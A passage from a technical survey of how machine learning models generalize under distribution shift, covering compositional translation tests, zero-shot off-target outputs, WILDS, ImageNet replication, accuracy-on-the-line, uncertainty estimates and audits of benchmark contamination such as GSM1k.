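| French | 60.1 | 57.1 | 0.95 |
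| Greek | 57.1 | 53.8 | 0.94 |
| Finnish | 50.5 | 48.3 | 0.96 |

The drop is consistent, but small compared with the drop on SCAN. One reason is that the divergence calculation left out the 200 most frequent words and those that occurred fewer than ten times. Combinations with those words could still be familiar, so even the maximum-divergence split was only partly new. chrF++ also gives partial credit, so the ratio isn't comparable to exact-match accuracy on SCAN.

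It is also weak evidence about differences between languages. The algorithm measured divergence only on the English sentences, so the Finnish translations may contain more or fewer new combinations than the German ones. Finnish has the best ratio but the lowest scores, so its ratio does not show that the system is best at Finnish.

Moisio and colleagues say they haven't conclusively shown that their benchmark tests compositional generalization. They checked that the test sentences in the two kinds of split were about equally long, at 17.6 and 17.3 words, but the sentences are different, so one set may simply be harder to translate. A system trained on much more data could help to check this. If it also scored lower on the same test set, new combinations would probably not be the whole reason for the lower scores.

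### Untrained language pairs

Researchers can also test a translation system on a new pairing of languages it was trained on. For example, they might train it to translate between English and French and between English and German, then have it translate from French to German. This is *zero-shot* translation, because the training data included no examples of that pair. A tag at the start of the input specifies the output language.

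Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, trained a Transformer on English paired with ten other languages. They tested it in the 90 translation directions between those ten and used a program to identify the language of each output. On average, 29% of the outputs were in the wrong language, rising to 95% for Turkish to Gujarati. Of the wrong-language outputs, 77% were in English and 15% were copies of the input. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) reports a similar pattern for 12 directions, where 98.9% of the wrong-language outputs were in English or the source language.

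Underdetermination offers a simple explanation. Every French sentence in the training data had an English translation, so the data fit both the intended rule, "write the language in the tag", and the rule "if the input isn't English, write English". The two rules give different outputs only in the zero-shot directions.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this. Multilingual systems usually share one vocabulary of word pieces across languages. When Chen and colleagues gave each language its own vocabulary in the part of the model that produces the output, the share of wrong-language outputs fell from 29% to 5%. But when they also separated the vocabularies in the part that processes the input, the share rose to 84%. They think this made the model associate the input language with an output language instead of using the tag.

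In one example, the system translated a French sentence about a survey in Australia into fluent, accurate English instead of the requested German. This looks more like goal misgeneralization than a capability failure. The output would score close to zero on a metric that compares it with the German reference, so researchers need to count wrong-language outputs separately to see what went wrong.

Zero-shot translations are often bad even when they are in the right language. *Towards a Better Understanding of Variations in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation Performance* (2023) reports scores from 0.1 to 34.6 on a version of BLEU for translation directions in which less than 5% of the outputs were in the wrong language.

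The counts of wrong-language output are approximate because the language identification program can miss sentences that mix languages. *Improving Multilingual Translation by Representation and Gradient Regularization* (2021) replaced 20% of the word pieces in reference translations with pieces from another language, and the program flagged only about 4% of the sentences. The paper also found some wrong-language output in translation directions included in training, although less of it, so a new language pair isn't the only cause.

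### Machine-translating a generalization benchmark

Most tests of compositional generalization are in English, and machine translation is an easy way to make versions in other languages. In 2022, Cui and colleagues used Google Translate to turn questions from CFQ into Hebrew, Kannada and Chinese. They kept the database query for each question as the correct output. If the translation changes a question's meaning, the query is no longer the correct output.

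*On Evaluating Multilingual Compositional Generalization with Translated Datasets* (Wang and Hershcovich, 2023) found that machine translation often changed the meaning of benchmark questions. For example, Google Translate split the verb "executive produce" in "Did Erika Mann's spouse executive produce Friedemann Bach", so the Chinese question was about the spouse's executive. In a manual check of 42 questions, 28.6% of Google's translations were unacceptable in both Chinese and Japanese.

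They therefore wrote grammar rules to translate the questions, and called the result MCWQ-R. All 42 questions in the check were acceptable in this version. The rules did not make the questions sound more natural, but they preserved the meaning much better. Wang and Hershcovich then fine-tuned mT5-small, a pretrained multilingual model, on each version. These are its exact-match scores:

| Questions | Random split | High-divergence splits |
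|---|---|---|
| English | 98.6% | 38.3% |
| Japanese, Google Translate | 92.4% | 30.8% |
| Japanese, grammar rules | 98.7% | 56.3% |
| Chinese, Google Translate | 91.8% | 36.3% |
| Chinese, grammar rules | 98.4% | 51.1% |

On the high-divergence splits, replacing Google's translations of the questions raised accuracy by 25.5 points in Japanese and 14.8 in Chinese. Some of the model's apparent failures on the first version were therefore due to errors in the questions.

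The cleaner translations also distorted the test by making it easier than the English one. Wang and Hershcovich explain that Japanese and Chinese sometimes express two different English constructions in the same way, so some questions that were new in English had an identical pattern in the training data after translation. They found only 58 such overlaps in Japanese and 37 in Chinese, which seems too few to explain gains of 13 to 18 points over English. The loss of grammatical variety may have made many other questions easier too.

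With a second model, built on another pretrained model, mBART50, the advantage over English was only 3 to 5 points, so the size of the advantage depends on the model. Wang and Hershcovich conclude that scores on translated benchmarks do not allow a fair comparison between languages. A faithful translation preserves each question's meaning but not the differences between training and test questions that the benchmark is supposed to control.

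### Retests on large language models

In *LexMatcher*, Yin, Zeng and colleagues (2024) repeated the CoGnition test with Llama 2, an open language model from 2023. They either put eight example translations in the prompt or fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on about 70,000 CoGnition sentence pairs.

| Model | Errors per instance | Phrases with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on CoGnition | 28.4% | 62.9% |
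| Llama 2, eight examples in the prompt | 68.6% | 87.4% |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned on a random sample | 18.5% | 43.9% |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned on a more balanced sample | 15.6% | 37.3% |

Fine-tuning helped, and a sample that covered the vocabulary more evenly helped a bit more. The prompted model's result is harder to interpret, because Llama 2 was bad at Chinese in general. On the WMT22 English-to-Chinese test, the 7-billion-parameter version had a BLEU score of 17, against 44 for GPT-4. CoGnition's automatic scorer may also give a prompted model too low a score, because it checks for dictionary translations of each word and can count a valid synonym as an error. A fine-tuned model learns which words the dataset uses.

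Llama 2 may also have seen many of the "new" phrases in pretraining, so a low error rate would be weak evidence of composition. But the fine-tuned model still mistranslated more than a third of these simple phrases in at least one context, so pretraining had not removed the problem. Current models are far better than Llama 2, so these figures are not an estimate of their error rates.

*Evaluating Structural Generalization in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) also tested Llama 2, among other models, using English and Japanese sentences generated by rules. As in COGS, the models did worse on new structures than on new uses of words. But they handled some structures that models had failed on in tests with logical forms, possibly because the translation test was fairer.

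The Europarl splits are difficult to use with large language models. Moisio and colleagues point out that their method doesn't directly apply when researchers can't change the pretraining data. The consistency tests by Dankers and colleagues avoid this problem because they only require changing the input and comparing two outputs.

"Zero-shot" is also a weaker claim for these models. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) traces their ability to translate before any fine-tuning to bilingual text that happened to be in the pretraining data. A model may therefore have seen many French–German translations, even if nobody deliberately trained it on that pair.

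Models still produce output in the wrong language. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored only 0.6 BLEU from English to Russian, and Yin and colleagues attribute its poor results in translation from English to this problem. Yet its COMET score was 63.8, compared with 87.8 for the version they fine-tuned. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) warns that COMET does not penalize output in the wrong language.

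In *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025), LlaMAX, a translator built on a language model, failed to produce Turkish or Japanese for more than 99% of sentences. A failure rate this high may come from the prompt or the setup. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (2026) counted outputs that were in the wrong language or contained unwanted explanations, and found that the prompt made a difference. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp produced the fewest such outputs of the models compared.

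Researchers can still control the data used to fine-tune a pretrained model. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Train*, varied how many training examples required information from an earlier sentence. For example, the German word for "it" depends on the gender of the noun it refers to. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on more English-to-Spanish examples of this kind, its accuracy on such examples rose from 47.9% to 69.4%. Its accuracy in choosing between formal and informal Spanish, which also depends on context, rose by only 0.5 points.

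This experiment used only one random seed, but smaller English–German models showed the same pattern over five seeds, and so did models that started from random weights. The models seem to have learned to handle one kind of problem without learning to use context in general.

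## Tests on real-world data and reports from use

Researchers who control the training data can decide which new phrases or language pairs a system will face, but users of a public translation service type whatever they want translated. To study how models handle such differences between training data and use, researchers train a model on one real dataset and test it on another. A drop in the score then reflects a difference that exists outside the laboratory, but it is harder to explain because real datasets usually differ in many ways at once.

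### News and Reddit comments

In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) built a test of translation from English to Russian. They trained Transformers on WMT 2020 data, mostly news and parliamentary text in fairly formal language. One test set was also news, from Global Voices. The other was 3,000 sentences from Reddit, with slang, profanity, missing punctuation and poor grammar.

A single model had a BLEU score of 29.5 out of 100 on the news and 21.0 on Reddit. Combining three models raised both scores by about half a point and left the gap unchanged.

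Some of this gap may come from the reference translations. Yandex, the Russian technology company behind the dataset, corrected the Reddit sentences' spelling, grammar and punctuation and had its own translators put them into Russian. A system that keeps a sloppy tone in Russian would therefore lose points, even if a reader preferred its translation. Reddit comments may also be harder for any system to translate. One could check by training a second system on a mixture that includes Reddit comments and testing it on the same 3,000 sentences. A score of 22 would mean that most of the gap came from the difficulty of the text or from the references, while a score of 29 would mean that most of it came from the shift.

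### Measuring the effect of a shift

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) made this kind of comparison wherever they had enough data for *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets. Its official splits fix which hospitals, countries or users supply the training data and which supply the test data. In one dataset, a model learns to find heads of wheat in photographs of European fields and is tested on North American ones. If the wheat grows more densely in the test fields, its heads are harder to find, and a model would do worse there even without a shift between training and test data. So Koh and colleagues trained another model on a training set of similar size, with photographs from both sets of fields, and tested both models on the same photographs.

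This was not possible for every dataset. These are six of the results:

| Task | In-distribution score | Out-of-distribution score | How the two scores differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat heads, new regions | 63.3 | 49.6 | Same test data, different training data |
| Land use in satellite images, later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | Same test data, different training data |
| Tumours in tissue slides, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | Same model, different test data |
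| Code completion, new repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | Same model, different test data |
| Toxic comments, worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | Average against worst group |
| Star ratings of reviews, new users | 71.9 | 53.8 | Average against a user at the 10th percentile |

The wheat and satellite results are the most convincing, because a model trained on the mixture did much better on the same images. The code comparison is also reasonable, since Koh and colleagues divided thousands of repositories at random. The tissue slides come from only five hospitals, so the slides from the test hospital may simply be harder. In the last two rows, some of the gap would exist without any shift, because the worst of many groups scores below the average.

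WILDS also can't show how often real shifts hurt performance, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets where the shift caused a large drop. They left out several others in which standard models lost little, including one on recognizing objects from a car in new locations. To reduce the drops, they tried three training methods that use information about where each example came from. These raised the worst group's accuracy on the toxic comments from 56% to between 66% and 70%, but on the other datasets they mostly made no difference or did harm.

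### New photographs for old benchmarks

A new test set can introduce a distribution shift even when it is carefully designed to avoid one. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. Researchers had been tuning their models on the same test images for almost ten years, which might have inflated the scores. The new images came from the original sources, and labellers followed the original instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

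Let $L_S$ be a model's error on the old test images and $L_{S'}$ its error on the new ones. Let $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ be its errors on the whole distributions from which the images came. Then:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The term $L_{D'} - L_{S'}$ is the effect of chance in sampling the new images. With 10,000 images, it is at most about one percentage point in either direction, far too small to explain the drop on ImageNet. The term $L_S - L_D$ is the effect of tuning on the old images, and $L_D - L_{D'}$ is the effect of a difference between the two distributions.

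Distinguishing the effect of tuning from that of a difference in distribution requires comparing many models. Newer models lost less accuracy on the new images than older ones did, which is evidence against tuning as the cause, because newer models are the result of more tuning on the old images. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a method that predates modern networks fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The order of the models hardly changed on either benchmark. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of the images they had collected.

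*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why the new ImageNet images were harder. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the old and new images on *selection frequency*, the share of annotators who agree that an image shows what its label says. But they estimated it from about ten annotators per image, and images with the same estimate can differ in their average true selection frequency if they come from different sources.

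Suppose that 90% of annotators would accept a clear image and 60% would accept a doubtful one. Suppose also that half of the newly collected candidates are clear, compared with 90% of the ImageNet images, which had already been through a selection process. If 8 of 10 annotators accept an image, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.62 that it is clear if it is a new candidate and 0.94 if it comes from ImageNet. Both images have an estimated selection frequency of 80%, but the expected true frequency is 78% for the new image and 88% for the ImageNet one. Matching new images to ImageNet images by estimated frequency therefore produces a test set with less recognizable images.

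Engstrom and colleagues remeasured the frequencies with 40 annotators per image. The average was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the new images had averaged slightly higher in the original measurements. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 of the original 11.7 points remained unexplained. Anzaku et al. (2024) recount a suggestion that images showing several objects may account for some of the rest.

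So most of the drop on ImageNet comes from images that people also found less clear, and it is weak evidence about whether the models had learned the wrong rules. That explanation does not fit CIFAR-10, because people do about equally well on its old and new images.

### Accuracy on the line

A model's accuracy on data from a new distribution can often be predicted from its accuracy on ordinary test data. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 image models of many types and plotted the two accuracies against each other. For many distribution shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The theoretical bound on error is far less informative, since it allows almost any accuracy on the new data when the shift is large.

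The line is straightest on *probit* axes, which replace an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a gain of one point is harder.

Recht and colleagues' ImageNet figures show how well this works. One can draw a line through just two models, AlexNet (56.5% on the old images, 44.0% on the new) and the best one (82.9% and 72.2%), and use it to predict two others:

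| Model | Old images | New images | Predicted, probit axes | Predicted, ordinary axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Fisher vectors (predates AlexNet) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 25.3% | 21.1% |

Miller and colleagues measured the fit with $R^2$, which is 1 if all the points lie on the line. It was 0.996 for 219 models on the new ImageNet images and 0.984 for 162 models on satellite images from later years. Training a model on less data, stopping its training early or changing its size moved its point along the line but not off it.

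They explain this with a simplified case in which two classes form two round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. A flat boundary separates them. If the centre of each cloud is a distance $m$ from the boundary and the clouds have a spread of $\sigma$, the accuracy is $\Phi(m/\sigma)$. Now suppose a shift multiplies the distance by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, and also pushes the clouds in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction runs almost parallel to any given boundary, so the push hardly matters. The new accuracy is about $\Phi(\alpha m / \gamma\sigma)$, and therefore

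$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy})$$

With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, a model with 95% accuracy falls to 87.5% and one with 80% falls to 72.2%. The slope is the same for every model because it depends only on the shift. The argument requires the direction of the push to be unrelated to the model. A model whose pretraining data contained inputs similar to the new ones could be above the line.

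Some evidence suggests that the same pattern holds in language models. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) used code as the out-of-distribution text. A model's ordinary loss (the quantity that training reduces) predicted its loss on code better than several measures of the geometry of its internal representations did.

This pattern makes out-of-distribution tests harder to compare. If each version of a language model is better than the last, scores on two unrelated shifts will rise together, which looks like evidence that the tests measure the same ability. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) therefore subtracts from each score the value predicted by the model's in-distribution performance, and correlates only the remainders.

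### Where the line breaks

In the tumour dataset from WILDS, a model's accuracy on slides from the training hospitals barely predicts its accuracy at a new hospital. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, the rate expected from guessing, to 95%. The variation remained after averaging each type of model over ten training runs, so random seeds alone don't explain it.

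It is hard to tell in advance which shifts will behave like this. $R^2$ was 0.990 when Miller and colleagues added fog to CIFAR-10 images, but 0.44 when they added random noise to each pixel independently. In the simplified case, the line should hold if the noise varies in the same directions as the images. With noise of that kind, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. This supports their explanation, but few people who deploy a model will know the statistical structure of a shift beforehand.

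Pretraining also has mixed effects. On wildlife photographs from new cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch, and the fit was looser, with an $R^2$ of 0.88 for the pretrained models and 0.54 for the others. On the satellite images, pretrained models scored higher on both tests but stayed on the same line as the others. Miller and colleagues suggest an explanation they did not test, which is that ImageNet shows objects from many angles, and this helps with new wildlife cameras but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly above.

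The correlation between ordinary and out-of-distribution accuracy can even be negative. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to cause this. They prove a lower bound on a linear classifier's out-of-distribution error under these conditions, and find the effect in both artificial and real datasets. When the correlation is negative, choosing the model with the best ordinary score tends to select one that does poorly on the new data.

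The line is therefore a good default expectation when a shift resembles those in which researchers have found it. For any other shift, evaluators need some labelled examples from the new data.

### Can a model's uncertainty reveal its errors?

Labelled examples are often unavailable, so some methods estimate a model's accuracy on new data from how confident its predictions are. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares many methods for predicting performance without labels and finds that they fail on datasets where an irrelevant attribute strongly tracks the right answer. When it tested five of these methods on one category of image at a time, which removes that association, their predictions ranked the models fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. A likely reason for the failures is that a model that relies on a shortcut is confident even when the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

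Malinin and colleagues asked whether a model's most uncertain individual translations are also its worst. They used an *error-retention curve*. To draw one, they ranked all translations by the model's uncertainty and replaced them with the references one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, recording the average error of the whole set after each replacement. A reference has no error, so the average falls quickly if the most uncertain translations are also the worst.

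Suppose four translations have errors of 80, 60, 20 and 0:

| Translations replaced | Worst replaced first | Random order (expected) | Best replaced first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 35 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 11.25 | 20 | 28.75 |

The area under the curve is a single score for a system in which a person translates the sentences the model is most uncertain about. A lower area is better. The area falls if the model translates better or if its uncertainty better predicts its errors.

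On the combined news and Reddit test, the area for a single model was 34.8. It was based on GLEU, a relative of BLEU for single sentences, on which the model averaged 26.8 out of 100. If the error is 100 minus that score, a random order would give an area of about 36.6. The model's uncertainty was therefore only slightly better than chance as a guide to its worst translations.

The model was better at recognizing unusual text. Given one random sentence from Reddit and one from the news, it was more uncertain about the Reddit sentence 79% of the time. Recognizing unfamiliar inputs is a different ability from detecting errors. In the weather-forecasting part of *Shifts*, the uncertainty measures that were best at detecting unfamiliar conditions were not the best at detecting errors.

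The poor result on errors may be partly due to the metric. GLEU penalizes every difference in wording, so even good translations have large errors, and these are similar in size. Malinin and colleagues warn that in such cases the curve mostly reflects the average error and depends little on the ranking. They also use a second curve, based only on whether each translation's error is below a fixed threshold. The test is worth repeating with human scores.

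Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020), in *Wat zei je?*, had more success with a different measure of uncertainty. They switched off random parts of a German-to-English Transformer, let it translate the sentence, and repeated this several times. For each pair of translations $y$ and $y'$, they computed

$$(1 - \text{BLEU}(y, y'))^2$$

and added up the results. Two nearly identical translations with a BLEU of 0.9 contribute 0.01, while two very different ones with a BLEU of 0.2 contribute 0.64.

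They then mixed 3,000 German sentences with 3,000 Dutch ones, which look similar but which the model could not translate. The half of the outputs with the least disagreement scored nearly as well as the German sentences alone, so most of the Dutch must have ended up in the other half. The usual measure of confidence, based on the probability the model gives to its own translation, separated the two languages much less well.

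Dutch is an easy case, because a program that identifies languages would also detect it. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained a model on 284,000 pairs of news commentary and tested it on parliamentary proceedings. Disagreement was again the better measure by a large margin. But it had the same advantage on ordinary news, so it may only be a better measure for models with little training data. Both experiments used small models that predate the current generation.

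### Languages and domains with little training data

Neural translation has long been weakest for languages with little training data and for text from unfamiliar domains. Large language models might help with both because they learn from a much wider range of text than a parallel corpus contains.

*Out of Distribution Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems* (Richburg, 2024) tested whether translation skill carries over to languages not used in fine-tuning. It compared the Tower models, versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned to translate a limited set of languages, with NLLB, a dedicated translation system for many languages. The stronger Tower model, with 13 billion parameters, was about as good as NLLB on average, even for languages not included in its fine-tuning. Its quality varied more for those languages, so the skill carried over to some but not others.

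The average probably overstates the Tower models' translation quality, because Richburg scored the translations with COMET, which does not reliably penalize output in the wrong language. The Tower models often made this error when they had not been fine-tuned on the target language, while 97–100% of NLLB's output was in the right language.

The human scores from WMT25 suggest that the best systems have since improved greatly. People rated the best machine translations into Bhojpuri very highly, even though it has far less training data than the major European languages. Shy-hunyuan-MT nearly matched the best system in Italian but was useless in Bhojpuri, which a user could not have guessed from trying it in Italian.

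The problem of low-resource languages has eased for some systems and some languages. Different people scored each language, so the scores don't show that machines now translate better into Bhojpuri than into Italian.

Some domains are still a problem in the same data, where human raters gave low scores to translations of transcribed speech. Speech recognition may be partly to blame, but someone who reads the translation of a video still gets a poor translation.

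It is also less clear what counts as an unfamiliar domain for current models. Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on translations in which people had marked the wrong words. They then tested it on FLORES+, a standard multilingual test set, which they called out-of-distribution. Their method had the best XCOMET score of those they compared. But FLORES+ is out-of-distribution only relative to the fine-tuning data. The pretraining data may have included similar text, or the test sentences themselves, a problem called contamination.

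### From benchmark scores to usefulness

All the tests described so far score outputs, but someone who relies on a system cares about what happens when those outputs are used. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) collected 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which systems with good test results did not deliver the expected benefit.

A widely used hospital system warns doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It appeared to do well in its developer's own validation, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases and wrongly raised an alert for 18% of patients, according to figures that Mondal and Bhardwaj cite. At those rates, if 70 of 1,000 patients had sepsis, the system would catch 23 of them and raise about 180 false alerts. Only about one alert in nine would be correct, and doctors might reasonably start to ignore the alerts.

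Observing a system in use can reveal a failure like this because it includes real patients and the consequences of each error. It was also possible to count the errors, because a hospital eventually finds out which patients had sepsis. Hospitals do not learn of translation errors in the same way, because a patient who needs a translated leaflet usually cannot check it against the original and may never learn that a "not" was missing. To count harmful errors, a hospital would have to ask people who read both languages to review a sample and judge what harm each error could cause.

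It would also have to report the results for each language. Suppose 1% of a hospital's Spanish leaflets and 20% of its Armenian ones contain a dangerous error, and nine patients in ten who need a translation read Spanish. The overall rate is

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 2.9\%$$

which sounds tolerable and describes neither group. Mondal and Bhardwaj call this *distributional concealment*. Their other two explanations for the gap between scores and benefits are that a convenient metric stands in for the real goal, and that tests measure immediate success but not lasting effects such as a loss of skill.

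They propose to measure *utility*, which they define as the change in what a person can do:

$$U = C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}$$

Each $C$ lists measurements of a person's ability to reach some goal, with and without the system. For the leaflets, one measurement could be the share of patients who take their medicine correctly. The definition takes into account what people would have without the system. A translation system with a 2% rate of dangerous errors is harmful if it replaces a professional interpreter, but may be a great improvement for patients who would otherwise get a leaflet they cannot read.

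The 28 cases are weak evidence about how well benchmark gains predict usefulness in general. They include only disappointing systems, so they cannot be used to estimate how many systems with similar scores turned out well. Some of the cases also come from tests of outputs rather than from use. For instance, Mondal and Bhardwaj cite a finding that nearly 40% of the programs from code-generating models had security weaknesses, but this figure does not measure how many of those programs were deployed or attacked.

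Better evidence would be plots like those of Miller and colleagues, with a benchmark score on one axis and an outcome for users on the other, for many systems in the same setting. Collecting this evidence would be slow and expensive, and the systems would probably be out of date by the time the results came in. The training data would usually be secret, so a good result in one hospital could reflect text the system had already seen, and the next hospital might not get the same result.

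## Audits of leaked tests, altered questions and wrong answer keys

Developers of large language models rarely publish their training data, so outside auditors usually cannot tell which tests are out-of-distribution. They can address this problem by rewriting the test, by training models on data they chose, or by using material that no model can have seen. They also have to check the answer key, because an error in the key can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

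### New questions for an old test

The simplest way to audit GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, is to write new problems of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced such a set, GSM1k. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, and several model families did worse at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

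A drop like this can mean that a model had seen the old questions or that the new ones are harder. Let $h$ be the effect of the extra difficulty and $c_m$ what model $m$ gained from having seen the old questions. Then

$$\text{old score} - \text{new score} = h + c_m$$

A model that has never seen the old questions has $c_m = 0$, so its drop measures $h$, the effect of the new questions being harder. If this model falls from 80% to 78% and a model that has seen the old questions falls from 80% to 72%, the harder questions explain 2 points of the second drop and leaked questions explain the other 6. The two models should start from similar scores, because a model near 100% may lose little even when the questions get harder.

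Outsiders seldom know for certain that a model hasn't trained on the test questions, but comparing many models helps. Even the best models lost a lot of accuracy on the new ImageNet photographs, which suggested that the images were harder. On GSM1k the best models lost almost no accuracy, so its problems are probably not much harder than those in GSM8K. The researchers also measured the likelihood of each model generating the GSM8K problems, which should be higher for a model that has trained on them. Models with a higher likelihood tended to lose more accuracy on GSM1k, which is good evidence that leaked questions caused part of the drop. But even the most affected model families could solve many problems they had never seen, so they had not just memorized answers.

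### The same questions with different numbers

Writing new problems by hand is slow. GSM-Symbolic, also from 2024, instead generates variants of GSM8K problems from templates. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, automated more of the work. A language model writes a formula for each problem, and a program checks that the formula gives the original answer. The model then proposes new numbers and lists the words to replace. The program makes the replacements and computes the new answer from the formula.

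In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, so the total is $48 + 48/2 = 72$. In the altered version, she sells clips to 30 friends in April and a fifth as many in May, which gives $30 + 30/5 = 36$.

Barker and colleagues altered only problems that GPT-OSS, an open model with 120 billion parameters, had solved in their original form. They took these from GSM8K and from MAWPS and MultiArith, two collections of shorter, more regular problems.

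| Test | Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma4 | 81.4% | 74.2% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1 | 83.0% | 80.6% |
| GSM8K | GPT-OSS | 94.3% | 87.8% |
| MAWPS | Gemma4 | 94.5% | 98.3% |
| MAWPS | DeepSeek-R1 | 88.4% | 96.6% |
| MAWPS | GPT-OSS | 95.9% | 98.8% |
| MultiArith | Gemma4 | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| MultiArith | DeepSeek-R1 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| MultiArith | GPT-OSS | 98.8% | 100.0% |

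(The two columns do not cover the same problems, because the altered questions leave out those that GPT-OSS originally got wrong.)

Barker and colleagues report that GSM8K scores fell by 12 to 26 points after they changed the numbers in the questions. They calculated each drop by subtracting the model's score on the altered questions from 100%. This is reasonable for GPT-OSS, which had solved the original version of every altered question, but not for the other two models. GPT-OSS solved 1,885 of the 2,000 original questions and Gemma4 solved 1,627, so Gemma4 must have solved between 80% and 86% of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved. If the altered questions were typical of those 1,885, changing the numbers lowered Gemma4's score by 6 to 12 points, not 26. The same calculation gives a drop of 1 to 7 points for DeepSeek-R1, instead of 19.

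The altered questions may also account for only part of GPT-OSS's 12-point drop. A model that gets a question right once may get it wrong the next time, so GPT-OSS might have lost some of those points on a second run of the unaltered questions.

Faulty questions could explain a further part of the drop. One problem mentions chairs with "a capacity of two people each" and later says that "the rest each had two people". If the software changes the number only in the first phrase, the question no longer matches its answer. Only 732 of the 1,885 GSM8K questions (39%) passed strict automatic checks, compared with about 95% for the other two tests. Nobody checked all of those that passed by hand. If 5% of them were still faulty, that would account for about two fifths of GPT-OSS's drop. All three models also took less than half as long on the altered GSM8K questions as on the originals. Either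 the remaining questions were simpler, or the two runs differed in some way other than the numbers.

Leaked questions are a weak explanation for the results as a whole. MAWPS and MultiArith are older than GSM8K and just as public, yet the models did very well on their altered versions. It seems more likely that the models can solve short problems whatever the numbers, and make more mistakes on long ones. A better test would rerun the models on the original versions of the same 732 questions and include a model that had certainly not trained on GSM8K.

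### Training on known data

Researchers who train a model themselves can deliberately add test material to its training data. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) did this for translation into and out of eight languages. The researchers removed test sentences from the training data, trained a baseline model, then trained others with test sentences mixed in. They used models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

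The larger models gained more from the leak, and the gain depended on when in training the test sentences appeared. The first result could be consistent with GSM1k, where the leading models showed the least overfitting, because those models may have had cleaner training data or been able to solve the problems without having seen them. Two model sizes are too few to predict the effect in a model a hundred times larger.

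A developer can also raise a score without leaking test items, by choosing training data that resembles the test. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Shadows*, call this benchmark-aligned data and contrast it with coverage-expanding data, which adds variety. They trained four 0.6-billion-parameter language models on about 1.2 trillion tokens each. The runs differed in the first half of the data or in the *learning rate*, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters.

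They judged the models mainly by statistics of their weights. Every weight matrix has a spectrum, a list of numbers that measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. An exponent $\alpha$ describes how quickly large values become rare in that list, and researchers often take an $\alpha$ between 2 and 6 as a sign of healthy training.

| First half of the training data | Learning rate | Matrices with $\alpha$ between 2 and 6 at the end |
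|---|---|---|
| Varied text | Falls during training | 78.6% |
| Varied text | Stays high | 61.2% |
| A random tenth of that text, repeated ten times | Falls during training | 81.3% |
| That text rewritten in commoner words and forms | Falls during training | 77.2% |

(All four models trained on the same varied text in the second half.)

Zou and colleagues conclude that a model can recover from repetition but a loss of variety does lasting damage. Their table supports this only weakly. All its percentages fit a total of 224 matrices, or seven for each of the model's 32 layers. If that is the total, the gap between 78.6% and 77.2% is three matrices. Changing only the learning rate had an effect more than ten times as large. Zou and colleagues found clearer differences in individual layers, especially late ones, but they seem to have done only one run per condition, so another random seed might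 give a different pattern.

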